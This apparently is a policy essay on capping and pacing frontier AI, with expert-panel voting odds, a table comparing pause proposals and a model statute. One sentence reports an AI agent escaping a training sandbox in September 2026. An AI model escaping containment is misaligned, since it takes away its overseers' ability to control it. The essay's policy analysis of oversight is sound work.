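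It would help to have experts judge how dangerous the next level of AI is and elected politicians decide how much danger to accept. If the same people do both, a politician who dislikes AI can dispute the evidence indefinitely.

The number of experts who have to agree makes a large difference. Suppose each member of a five-person panel has an 80% chance of approving a safe system and a 20% chance of approving an unsafe one.

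| Votes needed | Chance of approving a safe system | Chance of approving an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 33% | 0.03% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 94% | 5.8% |

Requiring four votes out of five, rather than all five, more than doubles the chance of approving a safe system and still rejects more than 99% of unsafe ones. These figures assume that the experts' errors are independent. Real experts read the same papers and make the same mistakes, so a real panel would do worse.

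### Steps and exemptions

Lifting a cap all at once takes only one decision, while lifting a cap with six levels takes six, and opponents can fight each of them. If researchers had solved alignment, going through the levels would also waste years. But the case for steps is stronger as long as nobody can be sure that alignment is solved, because regulators can watch how each new system behaves before they allow the next, and each step releases only part of the overhang.

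A cap could also exempt narrow AI for medicine and science, such as a model that only predicts the shape of proteins. Amodei lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later, and many voters have similar reasons to resent a delay. An exemption that worked would prevent the cap from delaying some cures.

The hard part of exempting narrow systems is defining "narrow". If the law defines it by purpose, a company can call a general system a medical one. A safer law would define it by what the system can do, and exempt only systems that can't write software, plan long tasks or do AI research. An exempt system that designs proteins could still help somebody make a weapon, so it would need other safeguards.

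If patients get most of what they want from exempt systems, they have less reason to campaign for lifting the cap. A generous exemption therefore makes a permanent cap less harmful but perhaps more likely. It still seems worthwhile on balance, because the benefits are fairly certain and the political effect is speculative.

### Research and overhang

A cap allows time for safety research, but that time is useful only if somebody does the research. Funding for this research should last exactly as long as the cap. A fee on large data centres would ensure that more reliably than a yearly vote on funding.

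Safety researchers also need relevant models to study. Amodei argues in his September essay that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were so unlike dangerous ones that studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If that is right, researchers trying to make superhuman AI safe may eventually need to build some. They could do so in a guarded facility, but that would carry its own risks. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

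The same facility would help make it possible to resume development, because some engineers would still know how to build the most advanced systems.

To limit the overhang in chips, Scher and colleagues propose banning anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. They would also restrict research on better algorithms, which is much more intrusive because inspectors would have to interview scientists and rely on whistleblowers. But a cap on finished models alone lets algorithms keep improving, and Stein-Perlman thinks that if China stole them, the United States would probably end its slowdown suddenly. An easier safeguard is to limit how quickly training runs can grow after each rise in the cap. This wouldn't stop algorithms from improving, but it would slow everyone who obeys the law.

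### What the existing proposals say

The main texts on capping, pausing or pacing AI answer these questions very unevenly. The oldest, an open letter from March 2023, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did.

| Proposal | How long | What ends it | If nobody acts | Who decides | Gaps and weak points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months | Not stated; the time was for writing shared safety protocols | Not stated | Laboratories, or governments if laboratories refuse | No rule for month seven |
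| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No end date | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Prohibition stays | Not stated | No test for either condition |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | As long as alignment takes, potentially decades | Safe development becomes possible | A standing ban, with adjustable thresholds | Executive Council, at first the US and China | Nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous |
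| Amodei, September 2026 | Hopes for "an extra year or two" | Companies have had time to make models safe and outside evaluators confirm it | Training continues at a slower pace | Companies, evaluators and governments | Most of it needs rivals or governments to agree |
| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | No end date; limits can loosen | Proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold | Limit stays | AI companies together | No first limit, checker or penalty |
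| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | 60 to 90 days per model at first | Time | Wait ends | A qualified agency, which could lengthen it | The agency could lengthen it substantially |
| Anthropic's own wait, November 2026 | 14 days per model | Time | Wait ends | Anthropic | Voluntary and very short |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | At least six weeks, from November to January | Time | Training starts | Anthropic | One company and one model |

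The strictest proposals for restricting AI have no end date, and only the weakest are sure to end. The Statement on Superintelligence is the most open to the objection that a temporary cap could become permanent. It asks that the prohibition not be lifted before both of its conditions hold, so meeting them would permit lifting the ban but not require it. OpenAI's version is better because it allows for several limits and ties the first to whether people can still monitor what models do, but it won't be a usable rule until someone defines what counts as monitoring.

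Amodei's second essay sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is the wait before a company may use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has set its own wait at 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Anthropic's other voluntary step, a delay in pretraining its next model.

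Häggström thinks these waits are far too short. He calculates that even if it took six more generations of Claude to reach the point of no return, six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days. He also objects to Anthropic's position that it will adopt the longer waits only if its competitors do. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its rivals decide.

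A more detailed calculation gives a delay of similar size. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the waits into the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because companies keep using their previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Each day of waiting gained 2.6 days with the shorter wait but 2.1 with the longer one, so gaining even one of the years that Amodei hopes for would probably take a wait of about six months or more. The forecasting model is speculative, but it would have to be very wrong for a 60-day wait to gain a year. An agency could lengthen the wait, so its powers matter more than the initial number of days.

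The AI Futures Project wants a much bigger first step. Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating a slowdown with China. If China is determined to race whatever happens, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This exit condition is unusual because it depends on what a rival government does rather than on whether AI is safe.

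None of this is close to becoming law. In October 2026 Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, said the company was still working out whether its pacing ideas could become policy language (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

### A model clause

The clause below is an example for a national law. It assumes three capability levels, with Level 1 at about the ability of top human experts and no limit beyond Level 3.

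1. No developer may train an AI system above the current level, which starts at Level 1. A licensed research facility may do so for safety research but may not release the system.
2. The Authority must publish a safety test for the next level within a year of this law and of each later rise. If it is late, the test in the schedule applies.
3. Once a year, five experts must rule within six months on whether the next level passes. If four agree, the limit rises by one level for every developer that uses the same safeguards. A rise from Level 3 removes the limit.
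4. The limit expires after three years unless the legislature renews it, for two years at a time. From the third renewal, the legislature must cite test results from the past year showing that the next level is still unsafe.
5. If the limit expires, it rises by one level. A new three-year term begins after every rise.
6. In the year after a rise, no training run may use more than twice the computing power of the largest earlier one.
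7. A fee on large data centres pays for the Authority, the experts, the facility and safety research while any limit applies.
8. Systems that can perform only a narrow medical or scientific task are exempt.

**If researchers solve alignment in three years**, the experts can approve Level 2 after about three and a half years. Each later rise takes up to eighteen months, with a year for the new test and six months for the ruling, so Level 3 follows at year five and the limit disappears at six and a half. If the experts have a 74% chance of recognising a safe system each time and each failure adds a year, the limit disappears after about seven and a half years on average.

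That is slow for a problem solved in year three. Smaller steps would be safer, but with six levels instead of three it would take at least eleven years. The Authority could speed this up by writing several tests in advance. Even if legislators came to like the cap and kept renewing it, the experts would still raise it unless legislators passed a new law to stop them.

**If nobody solves alignment in ten years**, the experts make nine rulings between the second year and the tenth. If each ruling has a 0.7% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe level, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 6%. The clause allows only one ruling a year to limit this risk. If five companies could each demand a separate ruling every year, the chance would be about 26%.

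The legislature also has to renew the limit in years three, five, seven and nine. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that all four pass is 66%. Under an ordinary sunset clause, the cap would therefore have a 34% chance of lapsing. Here a missed renewal raises the limit by one level, and the cap would end only after three misses in a row, in years three, six and nine, which has a 0.1% chance of happening.

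Level 2 might be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, and the clause can't prevent that. It also can't stop better algorithms from spreading to countries that ignore the cap, which would be a much bigger problem after ten years than after three. If the cap lasted until year eleven, the legislature would then have to renew it for a fifth time, using new test results from the research facility.
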